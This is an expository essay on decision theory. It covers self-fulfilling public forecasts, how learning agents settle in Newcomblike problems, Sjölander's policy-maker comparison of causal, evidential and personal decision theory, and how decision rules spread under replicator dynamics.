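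*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the answer for a forecast of a single number, x, between 0 and 1. Let R(x) be the outcome once people have reacted to the forecast. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, a value for which R(x) = x. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome, at least one fixed point exists. Simon's argument for this is geometric. In a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. The graph of R is such a line, and wherever it touches the diagonal, the outcome equals the forecast.

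Suppose the radio presenter now forecasts the share of drivers who will take the coast road. If a forecast of x leads to a share of R(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x, she can announce 50% and be right. But suppose everyone takes the coast road when the forecast is below 50%, and nobody does when it is 50% or more. Then no forecast is correct, because the share drops from 100% to 0% without passing through the values in between.

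The smoke-lovers also react abruptly if they calculate without error. Suppose half the robots are smoke-lovers, and for simplicity hold the figure for refraining at 50%. If the published figure for smokers is below 60%, all the smoke-lovers smoke and the true figure is nearly 100%. If it is above 60%, they all refrain and the true figure is 50%. Small random errors in their calculations turn this jump into a steep but continuous slope, which crosses the diagonal close to 60%. Without errors, a consistent state exists only because the smoke-lovers are indifferent at exactly 60% and can split in the right proportion.

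A fixed point can exist without being easy to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Repeatedly correcting the forecast doesn't always find the fixed point either. If R(x) = 1 − x, a forecast of 20% leads to an outcome of 80%, and a new forecast of 80% leads back to 20%, so the corrections never reach the fixed point at 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which repeatedly refitting a statistical model converges, which requires the population's reaction to be weak enough. The robots' generations cycle because their reaction is too strong.

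Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Demski's smoke-lovers behave like hermits, since each wants to smoke only if few of the others do. With the altered payoffs they behave like trackers, which is why that version has two consistent states. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers forecasters who keep correcting their forecasts to match the last outcome, and explains that which fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as where they started.

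A correct public prediction is less certain to exist in richer models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version in principle.

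Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can handle even abrupt reactions by randomising. The presenter could announce just under 50% on half the days and just over 50% on the rest. Everyone takes the coast road when the forecast is under 50%, and nobody does when it is over. Each day's forecast is off by about 50 percentage points, but the average forecast matches the average outcome, so a test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will find no error.

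Perdomo also proves that an accurate forecast can be as uninformative as any available. For example, if a bank's depositors believe whatever a newspaper prints, a run could happen with exactly the probability the newspaper gives. A forecast of 50% would then be perfectly accurate over many cases, but so would a forecast of 0%, which would also tell people what will happen and prevent a run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it looks best on the data its own use produces, and they compare such models to echo chambers. The robots' figures are stable in much the same way, because nothing in the record of a population that follows EDT would lead a smoke-lover to change its mind.

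### What learners settle on

The robots learn from a record of the whole population, but an agent could also learn from its own trials. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their learners keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, mostly take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes experiment. The rewards may depend on a learner's policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each act, as well as on the act it takes. For example, other drivers may start to cut off a self-driving car once they learn that it is timid.

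Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and keeps experimenting enough for its estimates to become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if, when the learner follows it, no other act has a higher expected reward than the ones it selects. If another act did, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would change.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner can't settle on the best policy because that policy isn't ratifiable. Let p be the learner's probability of taking one box. The predictor reads the policy and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. Taking both looks better by 5 whatever p is, so the learner does it more and more often, until p is nearly 0 and it gets about 5. If it always took one box, it would get 10.

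This result depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each individual act, and the learner can't randomise in a way that escapes prediction, the problem becomes an ordinary one where the environment responds only to acts. The learner would then find that taking one box pays more. Learning by trial and error therefore favours neither CDT nor EDT in general. Which one it favours depends on whether an experimental act changes what the predictor does.

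In Demski's example, a smoke-lover that could somehow live through many trials and record its own rewards would get −90 whenever it smoked and −100 whenever it refrained, so it would learn to smoke, as CDT recommends. Smoking is correlated with lower rewards across different robots, but that correlation disappears when one robot compares its own acts.

Bell and colleagues prove that at least one policy is ratifiable if rewards and other effects depend continuously on the policy, a condition that plays the same role for public forecasts. If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no ratifiable policy. They think continuity is realistic because even a predictor with access to an agent's code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times.

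Yet a learner may never reach a ratifiable policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10 and fleeing carries no penalty. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the best policy. A learner that always takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, can't settle on an even mixture. Learners that give similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates often did settle on the right mixture in simulations of a related problem. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost certainly never settle, because they tend to move away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it.

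The long-run frequencies of a learner's acts can converge even when its policy doesn't. This would happen across the robots' generations if they pooled their records. Suppose all 500,000 smoke-lovers in one generation smoke, and in each later generation the only smokers are 500 of each kind who smoke by accident. After 2,000 of these later generations, the record contains 1.5 million smoke-lovers and 1 million others among the smokers, so the share of smoke-lovers has fallen to 60%. The next generation of smoke-lovers then smokes, which raises the share, and later generations abstain until it falls again. The long-run record stays close to the consistent figures, but it doesn't describe any single generation, since in each one either all the smoke-lovers smoke on purpose or none do.

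Demski used random errors to spread the smoke-lovers across both acts, which works because there are many of them and their errors differ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses an earlier result in which players who face each other repeatedly, with small fixed disturbances in their payoffs, fail to learn to predict each other. The paper explains that rational players randomise only when two acts are exactly equal in value, and the disturbances almost always prevent that. Its own convergence result avoids this problem by restricting the possible policies to a countable list and giving each a positive prior probability.

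*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that idealised Bayesian agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting come to predict themselves and each other consistently. The paper also remarks that these agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in, which resembles how a follower of EDT treats an act as evidence. Demski's robots also predict consistently, so this result doesn't imply that the agents do well.

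A learner might avoid the limit on ratifiable policies by evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. It considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. With a predictor of accuracy α, always taking only the opaque box pays an average of 10α dollars and always taking both pays 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

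But they gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn in this problem. Its success shows that an agent can choose the best policy when it already knows how the environment responds to its policy. Bell and colleagues' learners had to learn the rewards by acting, and it is still an open question whether an agent that evaluates policies could do that reliably.

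## Scoring a decision theory by imposing it on everyone

Writers on decision theory often claim that one rule outperforms another without defining good performance. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers count all the money they leave with, while two-boxers count only the money their choice can add. Sjölander says that claims made without an explicit measure risk being little more than subjective opinions. He proposes imagining a policy-maker who can set everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and scoring each theory by the average utility the population would then have.

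### Agents, theories and models

Each assignment in Sjölander's causal model has a background factor, which stands for all the causes the model doesn't list. Let ε be the full list of one person's background factors. Given ε, the assignments determine everything else about that person, including whether she has the lesion, whether she smokes and how well off she is. Sjölander therefore treats an agent as a value of ε and a population as a probability distribution over such values.

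He then adds two variables. D is the decision theory a person follows, and M is her model of the population, which contains the figures she believes. D can affect M, because a follower of CDT may think harder about what smoking causes than about what it correlates with. For followers of the two standard rules, D and M settle the act A:

If D = EDT and M = m, then A is the a that maximises E(U | A = a; m).

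If D = CDT and M = m, then A is the a that maximises E(U(a); m).

The m after the semicolon marks a figure as the person's belief, which may differ from the true figure. With separate symbols, we can ask how well a rule does when its followers are wrong about the figure.

Finally, let U(d) be the utility a person would have if something set her theory to d. The policy-maker's score for d is the population average,

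E(U(d)).

This can differ greatly from how well followers of d are doing now. In Neal's population, with the running example's numbers, the EDT followers refrain and average −20, while the CDT followers smoke and average −70. But if the policy-maker imposed EDT on everyone and lesion rates stayed the same, the average would be −50, and if she imposed CDT it would be −40. MacAskill remarks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she adopts EDT. His hope makes sense if her theory is a sign of her genes, but he couldn't protect her by teaching her EDT.

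In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) had already proposed testing decision theories the way a pharmacist tests drugs. He argues that the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about what the experiment should vary. If it varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes wins by $1,000. If it varies the theory and lets the prediction change accordingly, theories that recommend taking one box win. Greene requires everyone in these experiments to have accurate beliefs, since nobody would judge a flu treatment by whether it helps people who wrongly think they have the flu.

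### Why CDT scores at least as well as EDT

Sjölander also assumes accurate beliefs, but only about the figures that each theory uses. Let M(d) be the model a person would have if something set her theory to d. For EDT and CDT, his first assumption is that

E(U | A = a; M(EDT)) = E(U | A = a)

E(U(a); M(CDT)) = E(U(a)).

A follower of CDT may be wrong about correlations, and a follower of EDT may be wrong about causes.

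His second assumption is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to. If U(a, d) is a person's utility when something sets both her act and her theory, then

U(a, d) = U(a).

This would be false if, for example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

From the first assumption, Sjölander proves that if everyone follows EDT, everyone performs the same act, and that the same is true of CDT. All the followers of a theory have the same correct figures, so they all find the same act at the top of the list. (The proof takes for granted that no two acts tie for first place.)

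He then proves that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act:

E(U(CDT)) ≥ E(U(d)) whenever A(d) is the same for everyone.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that imposing d makes everyone perform some act b.
2. Since d affects utility only through the act, the average is E(U(b)).
3. Followers of CDT know the true value of E(U(a)) for every act and choose the act with the highest, so their average is the highest of these values.
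4. The highest value can't be lower than E(U(b)).

Under EDT, everyone performs the same act, so CDT scores at least as well as EDT. In the running example, CDT scores −40 and EDT scores −50.

The one-word rule "smoke" would also score −40. So on a single problem, CDT does as well as the best order the policy-maker could give everyone. To distinguish CDT from an order that happens to suit one problem, she would have to score both on many problems.

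### Personal decision theory

The best order for everyone may be a bad order for many of them. Sjölander therefore proposes a third rule, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each person chooses the act that she expects to be best for herself. In symbols, a follower picks the a that maximises

E(U(a, ε) | ε; m),

where U(a, ε) is the utility that this particular person would get from a. His assumption of correct models is much stronger here. It requires each follower of PDT to know exactly what every act would bring her.

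With that assumption, no theory can score a higher average than PDT, because PDT gives each person the highest utility that any of her acts could give her.

To show how PDT can beat CDT, Sjölander imagines people who differ in whether smoking suits them. Utility is either 1 (high) or 0 (low). Let p01 be the share of people who get 0 if they refrain and 1 if they smoke, and p10 the share who get 1 if they refrain and 0 if they smoke. Nobody is indifferent, so the two shares add up to 1. The average is then p10 if nobody smokes and p01 if everyone does. (Sjölander's paper has these two averages the wrong way round, but the comparison between the theories comes out the same after the correction.) Suppose that smoking suits 600 people out of 1,000:

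| | 600 whom smoking suits | 400 whom refraining suits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refrains | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Everyone smokes (CDT) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each does what suits her (PDT) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

PDT has no such advantage in the running example. Smoking is better by 10 for both carriers and non-carriers, so followers of PDT all smoke and average −40, like followers of CDT.

Some of PDT's advantage comes from an unusual definition of CDT. Sjölander defines a follower of CDT as someone who maximises an average over the whole population, which includes other people's tastes. In Demski's robot example, followers of CDT in this sense would average over both kinds of robot, so all the robots would smoke, for an average of −45.5. Demski instead has each follower of CDT use its own utilities, which gives an average of −45, the same as PDT would.

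Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant something like PDT by "CDT" all along, though he found no clear statement of it. Gallow comes close to stating it. The causalist in his dialogue asks how much she herself would like each outcome and weights the answers by her own probabilities, so she doesn't need to know for certain what each act would bring her. But someone who knew that smoking didn't suit her would refrain under that version of CDT, whether or not it suited most people.

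Sjölander adds that the distinction between evidential and causal utility makes little sense for a single agent, because an act gives her the same utility whether she chooses it or something makes her perform it. This holds only for the act she actually performs. Because ε describes her completely, it already determines what she will do, and every other act has probability zero given ε. The conditional expected utility of those other acts is therefore undefined, but their causal expected utility, U(a, ε), still exists. So only the causal version of PDT, not the evidential one, can compare the act she performs with the alternatives.

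### Which population the evidential figures describe

The assumption that EDT followers have correct models is harder to interpret because EDT is circular, as Sjölander admits. He answers that people choose using a model that reality may later match, but this doesn't cover the case where reality doesn't match it. The calculations below apply his definitions to the running example and aren't in his paper.

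Suppose the figures describe the population before the policy-maker intervenes. This is the literal reading of the assumption, since E(U | A = a) does not refer to her intervention. Everyone then refrains, and the figures, which were correct at the start, become false.

Sjölander's remark that reality may turn out to match the model suggests instead that the figures should describe the population after the change. But if everyone refrains, the figure for smoking is undefined, because his formula divides by the share of people who smoke. If EDT followers can assign any figure to an act that nobody performs, they may either all refrain because they put smoking below −50, or all smoke because they put refraining below −40.

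| Population that the figures describe | Smoking | Refraining | Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | −70 | −20 | Refrain | −50 |
| After it, if nobody smokes | undefined | −50 | Refrain | −50 |
| After it, if everybody smokes | −40 | undefined | Smoke | −40 |

Both figures would be defined if smoking and refraining tied. Suppose 500 people smoke, of whom 275 have the lesion, and the other 500 refrain, of whom 225 have it. Smoking scores 10 − 55 = −45, and refraining also scores −45. Every follower of EDT is indifferent, so both groups are following the rule, and their figures are accurate for the population they now form. The average is −45. Something would have to make indifferent carriers smoke slightly more often than indifferent non-carriers, and this is the only case here in which EDT followers don't all act alike.

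CDT's −40 is at least as good as all of these results. The proof that CDT beats any uniform rule doesn't depend on the EDT followers' figures. It requires only that they all perform the same act, which they would also do if they shared false figures. Sjölander could therefore replace the troublesome half of his assumption with the weaker one that all EDT followers use the same figures and break ties in the same way, and CDT would keep its advantage whichever population the figures describe.

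EDT could lose that advantage if its followers acted differently from one another. With the altered payoffs for Demski's robots, smoke-lovers under EDT smoke on purpose and ordinary robots refrain, so the average payoff is 5, compared with 0 under CDT, where every robot refrains. Sjölander's theorems don't apply to these robots because they choose using their own utilities.

Sjölander notes that the causal figures don't have the same problem, because what smoking would do to a person is settled before anyone decides. But this also depends on his restriction to agents who act independently. He leaves interactions between agents to future work. In the earlier example, ten people each win $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they all follow CDT and expect the others to stay at home, they get nothing, whereas a rule that required them to vote would give each of them $999,000. That rule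 beats CDT even though it gives everyone the same act. By imposing a rule on all ten voters, the policy-maker changes each voter's prospects through what the other nine do as well as what the voter does.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

The assumption that a theory affects outcomes only through acts also fails in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor may respond to the theory itself. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent this by giving the agent's decision rule its own node in the causal diagram and letting the prediction depend on it. Sjölander draws a similar arrow from D to the prediction. With that arrow, his theorems no longer guarantee anything, so he calculates the scores directly.

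Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Everyone who follows CDT takes both boxes, and so does everyone who follows PDT. Everyone who follows EDT takes one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let q(d) be the chance that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes if the policy-maker imposes d. Then

E(U(CDT)) = x + z(1 − q(CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = z(1 − q(EDT)).

Sjölander writes Δ for q(CDT) − q(EDT), the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of an empty box. Subtracting one score from the other shows that CDT wins when

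Δ < x/z.

For $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. Three kinds of predictor show how the result depends on Δ:

| How the predictor works | q(CDT) | q(EDT) | Δ | CDT average | EDT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the chooser's reasoning | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Picks up a faint clue to it | 50.2% | 50% | 0.002 | $499,000 | $500,000 |
| Goes only by nationality | 50% | 50% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

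We can't infer Δ from a predictor's past accuracy. MacAskill's predictor who goes by nationality may have an excellent record, but if a law made everyone follow EDT, she would still expect the English to take both boxes, and each person would give up $1,000 for nothing. EDT recommends taking one box when the chance of a two-box prediction is more than 0.001 higher among people who take both boxes than among people who take one. The policy-maker should want that advice only if imposing EDT also lowers the chance of a two-box prediction by more than 0.001. EDT can therefore fail in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as in the smoking lesion, when changing people's choices doesn't change what those choices were correlated with in the old population.

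Sjölander assumes that rules that recommend the same act to everyone get the same predictions. Every rule that recommends one box then scores the same as EDT, and every rule that recommends both boxes scores the same as CDT.

The score also depends on when the policy is imposed. If the predictor finished before the policy-maker stepped in, Δ is 0 however good the predictor was, and CDT wins by $1,000. Greene similarly argues that if a prediction was made before a person's birth, an experiment that varied it would test whatever produced the person, not her decision theory. A defender of FDT would object that this builds causation into the score, since the score counts only what an imposed theory can still influence.

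A rule that randomises might do better than all of these. Sjölander considers rules that take both boxes with probability p, and lets the chance of a two-box prediction rise smoothly with p. Increasing p raises the average payoff as long as that chance rises by less than x/z times the increase in p. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box for anyone more likely to take one box than two. A rule that takes both boxes 49% of the time would then average $1,000,490, which neither EDT nor CDT can reach.

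### What people know about themselves

PDT's guarantee requires knowledge that people rarely have. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that nobody can both take a drug and not take it, so nobody can observe the drug's full effect on one person. Suppose 10% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients die in a trial. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities.

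Mueller and Pearl show that records of what people choose for themselves can sometimes help. In their invented example, 49% of men survive if a trial gives them a drug and 21% if it doesn't. Outside the trial, where men choose whether to take the drug, 70% survive. Only 21% would have survived without the drug, so it must have saved at least 49% of all men. It can't have saved more, because only 49% survive when everyone takes it. So all the men who survive with the drug would have died without it, and the 21% who survive without it would have died with it. The other 30% die either way.

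If a policy-maker imposed Sjölander's CDT on these men, all of them would take the drug and 49% would survive. Under PDT, given the knowledge it assumes, 70% would survive, the same rate as among men left to themselves, who had somehow all made the right choice. Imposing CDT would therefore kill the 21% who had been right to avoid the drug. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) similarly warns against treating everyone in a group because the average effect is good. In its example, doing so would harm five of the ten people in the group.

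But a man can't tell from these percentages which group he is in. If he knows nothing else about himself, his best estimate is a 49% chance of survival with the drug and 21% without it, so PDT and CDT both recommend taking it. Mueller and Pearl would also want him to consider the 21% chance that the drug would kill him when he would otherwise have lived. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" because it relies on what would have happened under the treatment a patient didn't get, which nobody can observe. PDT compares only what the man can expect from each act, so it doesn't need this counterfactual figure.

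Partial self-knowledge can still help. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 600 of whom are suited to smoking, take a test that correctly identifies what suits them 80% of the time. If they all follow the test, 800 of them get 1, so the average is 0.8, which is better than CDT's 0.6 but well short of 1. If they instead trust a hunch that is right only half the time, the average falls to 0.5, which is worse than under CDT. A policy-maker would therefore have to find out how well people know themselves before teaching them PDT.

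### The policy-maker's question and the agent's

Sjölander says that the right measure depends on one's perspective, and that he has chosen the policy-maker's. If the predictor follows people's reasoning, the policy-maker should impose a rule of taking one box. But someone already in front of the boxes can't impose anything on the population or on her past self, and a causal theorist will still tell her to take both.

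MacAskill compares this to chess. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. In the same way, CDT might be the right standard for judging acts even if another rule would be better to follow. He thinks none of the standard theories would be the best rule for real people, because their brains couldn't handle the calculations. To get from the best rule for everyone to the right act for one person, we need a further principle. MacAskill mentions one, modelled on rule-consequentialism, that a causal theorist has no reason to accept. Under this principle, the right act is the one that conforms to the rules that would work best if everybody followed them.

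Greene replies that it is odd to regard rationality as a hindrance. He thinks that if we give everyone the same goals and remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. Gallow's causalist thinks this leaves a lot of luck in place, and she would compare both choices over the same run of boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, two-boxers find the million in 10% of cases and average $101,000. If they had faced the same boxes but taken only one each time, they would have averaged $100,000.

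But that comparison can make every option look worse than the alternative. In another of Gallow's games, the predictor is right 80% of the time and leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the player not to choose. A player who chooses black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white in the same cases. The same is true with the colours reversed. The causalist responds by comparing strategies that may randomise, which complicates a seemingly simple way to make the contest fair. The policy-maker's score avoids this problem because always choosing black and always choosing white both average $20.

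The policy-maker's ranking still depends on which problems the population faces. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any pair of theories, one can invent cases in which the first does better on average and others in which the second does. A policy-maker choosing one theory for all occasions would have to estimate how often people meet accurate predictors and how often they meet correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion. A person who faces only the smoking lesion problem needs no such estimate, because no predictor responds to her theory and the policy-maker also wants the act that is best for her.

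## What happens when a rule spreads through a mixed population

Sjölander's policy-maker changes everyone's decision theory at once. In practice, people mostly learn how to choose from parents, teachers and successful neighbours, so a new rule starts with a few followers living among people who choose differently. The rule may never spread further, even if it would serve everyone well if they all adopted it, and it may spread even if it serves everyone badly.

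### Replicator dynamics

Biologists and economists often model such a process with replicator dynamics, in which the share of a rule grows when its followers do better than average and shrinks when they do worse. Let p be the share of people who follow rule A, F(A) the average payoff of its followers, and F the average payoff of the whole population. In the next generation the share is

p′ = p × F(A) / F.

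A generation can be literal, with payoffs standing for numbers of surviving children, or it can be a round of imitation, in which people copy others in proportion to how well they have done. The formula requires positive payoffs, but we can add the same constant to everyone's payoff without changing whether a rule's share of the population grows or shrinks.

A simple version of the prisoner's dilemma suits this model. A cooperator gives up c so that her partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. If pairs form at random, everyone has the same chance p of meeting a cooperator. Cooperators then average 3p − 1 and defectors average 3p, so defectors get 1 more whatever p is.

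A few defectors in a population of cooperators get about 3 each, while the cooperators get about 2. The defectors' share grows until nearly everyone defects and gets about 0. Defection fails the collective test even though defectors do better than cooperators at every stage.

### Why a dominated strategy can spread

Cooperation is a dominated strategy here, since defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whatever the partner does. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, shows that a dominated strategy can still spread if its followers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Cooperators then have cooperative partners more often than defectors do, which can outweigh the payoff they give up by cooperating.

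To predict which strategy grows, we have to average each strategy's payoffs over the partners its own followers meet. Write P(C | C) for a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and P(C | D) for a defector's. Then

F(C) = b × P(C | C) − c

F(D) = b × P(C | D).

These are conditional expected payoffs, and the calculation has the same form as Jeffrey's version of EDT. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, contrasts Jeffrey's approach with that of the statistician Leonard Savage, which uses unconditional probabilities. Savage's calculation predicts growth correctly when pairing is random, but Jeffrey's is needed when pairing is correlated.

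Now suppose each person meets someone of her own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The number r measures assortment, the tendency of like to meet like. The condition for cooperation to spread follows in three steps:

1. A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability P(C | C) = r + (1 − r)p.
2. A defector meets a cooperator with probability P(C | D) = (1 − r)p.
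3. The difference between these probabilities is r, so F(C) − F(D) = rb − c.

Cooperators gain when rb exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they need r to be above one third. If 10% of the population cooperates, the averages are these:

| Assortment r | Cooperator meets cooperator | Defector meets cooperator | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | −0.70 | 0.30 |
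| 0.2 | 28% | 8% | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who used it to explain altruism among relatives. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Theodore Bergstrom calls r the index of assortativity and calculates it for relatives who inherit their strategies genetically or culturally. But Hamilton says, in a passage Skyrms quotes, that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because a gene for altruism also affects where they settle.

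The condition matches EDT's advice in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, where b was $1,000,000 and c was $1,000. If the twin makes the same choice with probability q, then r = 2q − 1, so r exceeds c/b = 0.001 exactly when q exceeds 0.5005.

Skyrms warns against a popular shortcut, in which each player counts part of a relative's payoff as her own. Suppose clones play a game in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones always share a strategy, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation spreads. Under the shortcut, a clone adds her partner's whole payoff to her own. Two cooperators then score 6 each, but a defector paired with a cooperator scores 8, which wrongly implies that defectors would do well among cooperators. Conditional payoffs avoid this mistake because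 they give no weight to pairings that never occur.

### Adaptive ratifiability

A strategy that spreads when half the population follows it might decline when hardly anyone does. Biologists therefore ask whether a nearly universal strategy would remain so if a few individuals followed a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. The usual definition assumes random pairing, and Skyrms generalises it to correlated pairing by adapting Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable act.

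Skyrms calls a strategy adaptively ratifiable if its followers do better than the population average whenever nearly everyone follows it. Jeffrey's agent supposes that she has made a final decision, whereas Skyrms supposes that nearly everyone has settled on a strategy and checks whether it still earns the most. Skyrms's test also avoids EDT's problem with acts that nobody performs, because a few people still follow the alternative.

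With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is adaptively ratifiable when r is above one third, and defection when r is below it. Only one strategy is ratifiable at a time because this game's costs and benefits are additive. Okasha and Martens note in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original theory also assumed additivity.

In Regan's game with Whiff and Poof, how much a player gains by pushing depends on what the other player does. Two people who push get 10 each, two who hold back get 6 each, and a mixed pair gets 0. If pairs form at random and a share p of people push, pushers average 10p and the others average 6(1 − p), so pushing spreads only if more than 37.5% of people already push. Both strategies are adaptively ratifiable, and a small group of pushers would die out even though everyone would be better off if pushing took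 over. Pushing can spread from a tiny share only if r, the chance that a rare pusher is paired with another pusher, is above 0.6, because a rare pusher averages 10r and almost everyone else gets 6.

### Followers who reason about each other

Bergstrom's cooperators and defectors are hardwired, but someone who follows a decision theory may act differently depending on how many others follow it. Suppose that followers of FDT and CDT play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1. Pairs form at random, and nobody can tell which rule her partner follows, though everyone knows that the share of FDT followers is p. (This example is not from Skyrms or Bergstrom.)

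A follower of FDT reasons that other FDT followers will choose as she does and that CDT followers will defect whatever she does. Cooperating is therefore worth 3p − 1 to her, where p is the share of FDT followers, and defecting is worth 0, so she cooperates if p is above one third. CDT followers then average 3p, because they meet the same mix of partners but don't give up the 1 point that cooperating takes. If 60% of the population follows FDT, FDT followers average 0.8 and CDT followers average 1.8. The share of FDT followers falls until it reaches one third. Below that point they defect too, so everyone gets 0 and neither rule has an advantage.

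FDT does much better if people can recognise each other's rules. Its followers then cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, so they average 2p while followers of CDT get 0. Even a tiny group would grow. FDT followers would also spread without recognition if assortment were above one third, since enough of their partners would be other FDT followers.

A population that follows only FDT gets 2 per person in this game, and one that follows only CDT gets 0. Someone who follows FDT considers what would happen if everyone who shares her procedure changed together, whereas replicator dynamics depend on how her payoff compares with those of people who use another rule. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has FDT compete directly with other decision theories and argues that FDT's advantages extend to classical games. In a game like this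 one, the outcome of such a competition depends heavily on what the players know about each other's rules.

### The smoking lesion under selection

The figures in the running example are enough to apply replicator dynamics to the smoking lesion, though none of these papers does so. Suppose one group follows CDT and smokes, while another follows EDT with the old lesion rates and refrains. Suppose also that children inherit their parents' rule and that the lesion affects half of each group. Smokers then average −40 and refrainers −50. The smoking rule does better by 10 at every frequency, so it spreads however few people start with it.

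Adding 200 to every payoff makes them all positive, and the averages become 160 and 150. If 1% of people follow the smoking rule at the start, more than half will follow it after 72 generations. With a different constant, the rule would still spread, but at a different speed.

Now suppose that a single gene influences both how people choose and whether they get the lesion, a biological version of Neal's lesion that affects the decision rule. In every generation, 80% of people who inherit the smoking rule have the lesion, compared with 20% of those who inherit the refraining rule.

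| How the lesion spreads | Smoking rule's average | Refraining rule's average | Rule that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the rule | −40 | −50 | Smoking |
| With the rule | −70 | −20 | Refraining |

With the same constant added, the payoffs are 130 for the smoking rule and 180 for the refraining rule. If half the population follows each rule at the start, fewer than 1% will follow the smoking rule after 15 generations. The EDT followers' figures stay accurate as long as a few smokers remain, even though refraining still doesn't protect anyone.

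We can see this by adding a few people who inherit the tendency to smoke without the gene that makes the lesion more likely. Only 20% of them have the lesion, so they average −10, while the refrainers average −20. This new smoking rule would spread until it replaced the refraining rule, so the old smoking rule lost only because the people who inherited it were more likely to have the lesion.

The same thing can happen without any new type of person. Suppose that children inherit the rule and the lesion as separate traits, and always match their parents in both. The population starts with the proportions in the running example:

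| | Utility | Share at the start | After 6 generations | After 60 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, lesion | −90 | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| Smoke, no lesion | 10 | 10% | 25% | 82% |
| Refrain, lesion | −100 | 10% | under 1% | 0% |
| Refrain, no lesion | 0 | 40% | 73% | 18% |

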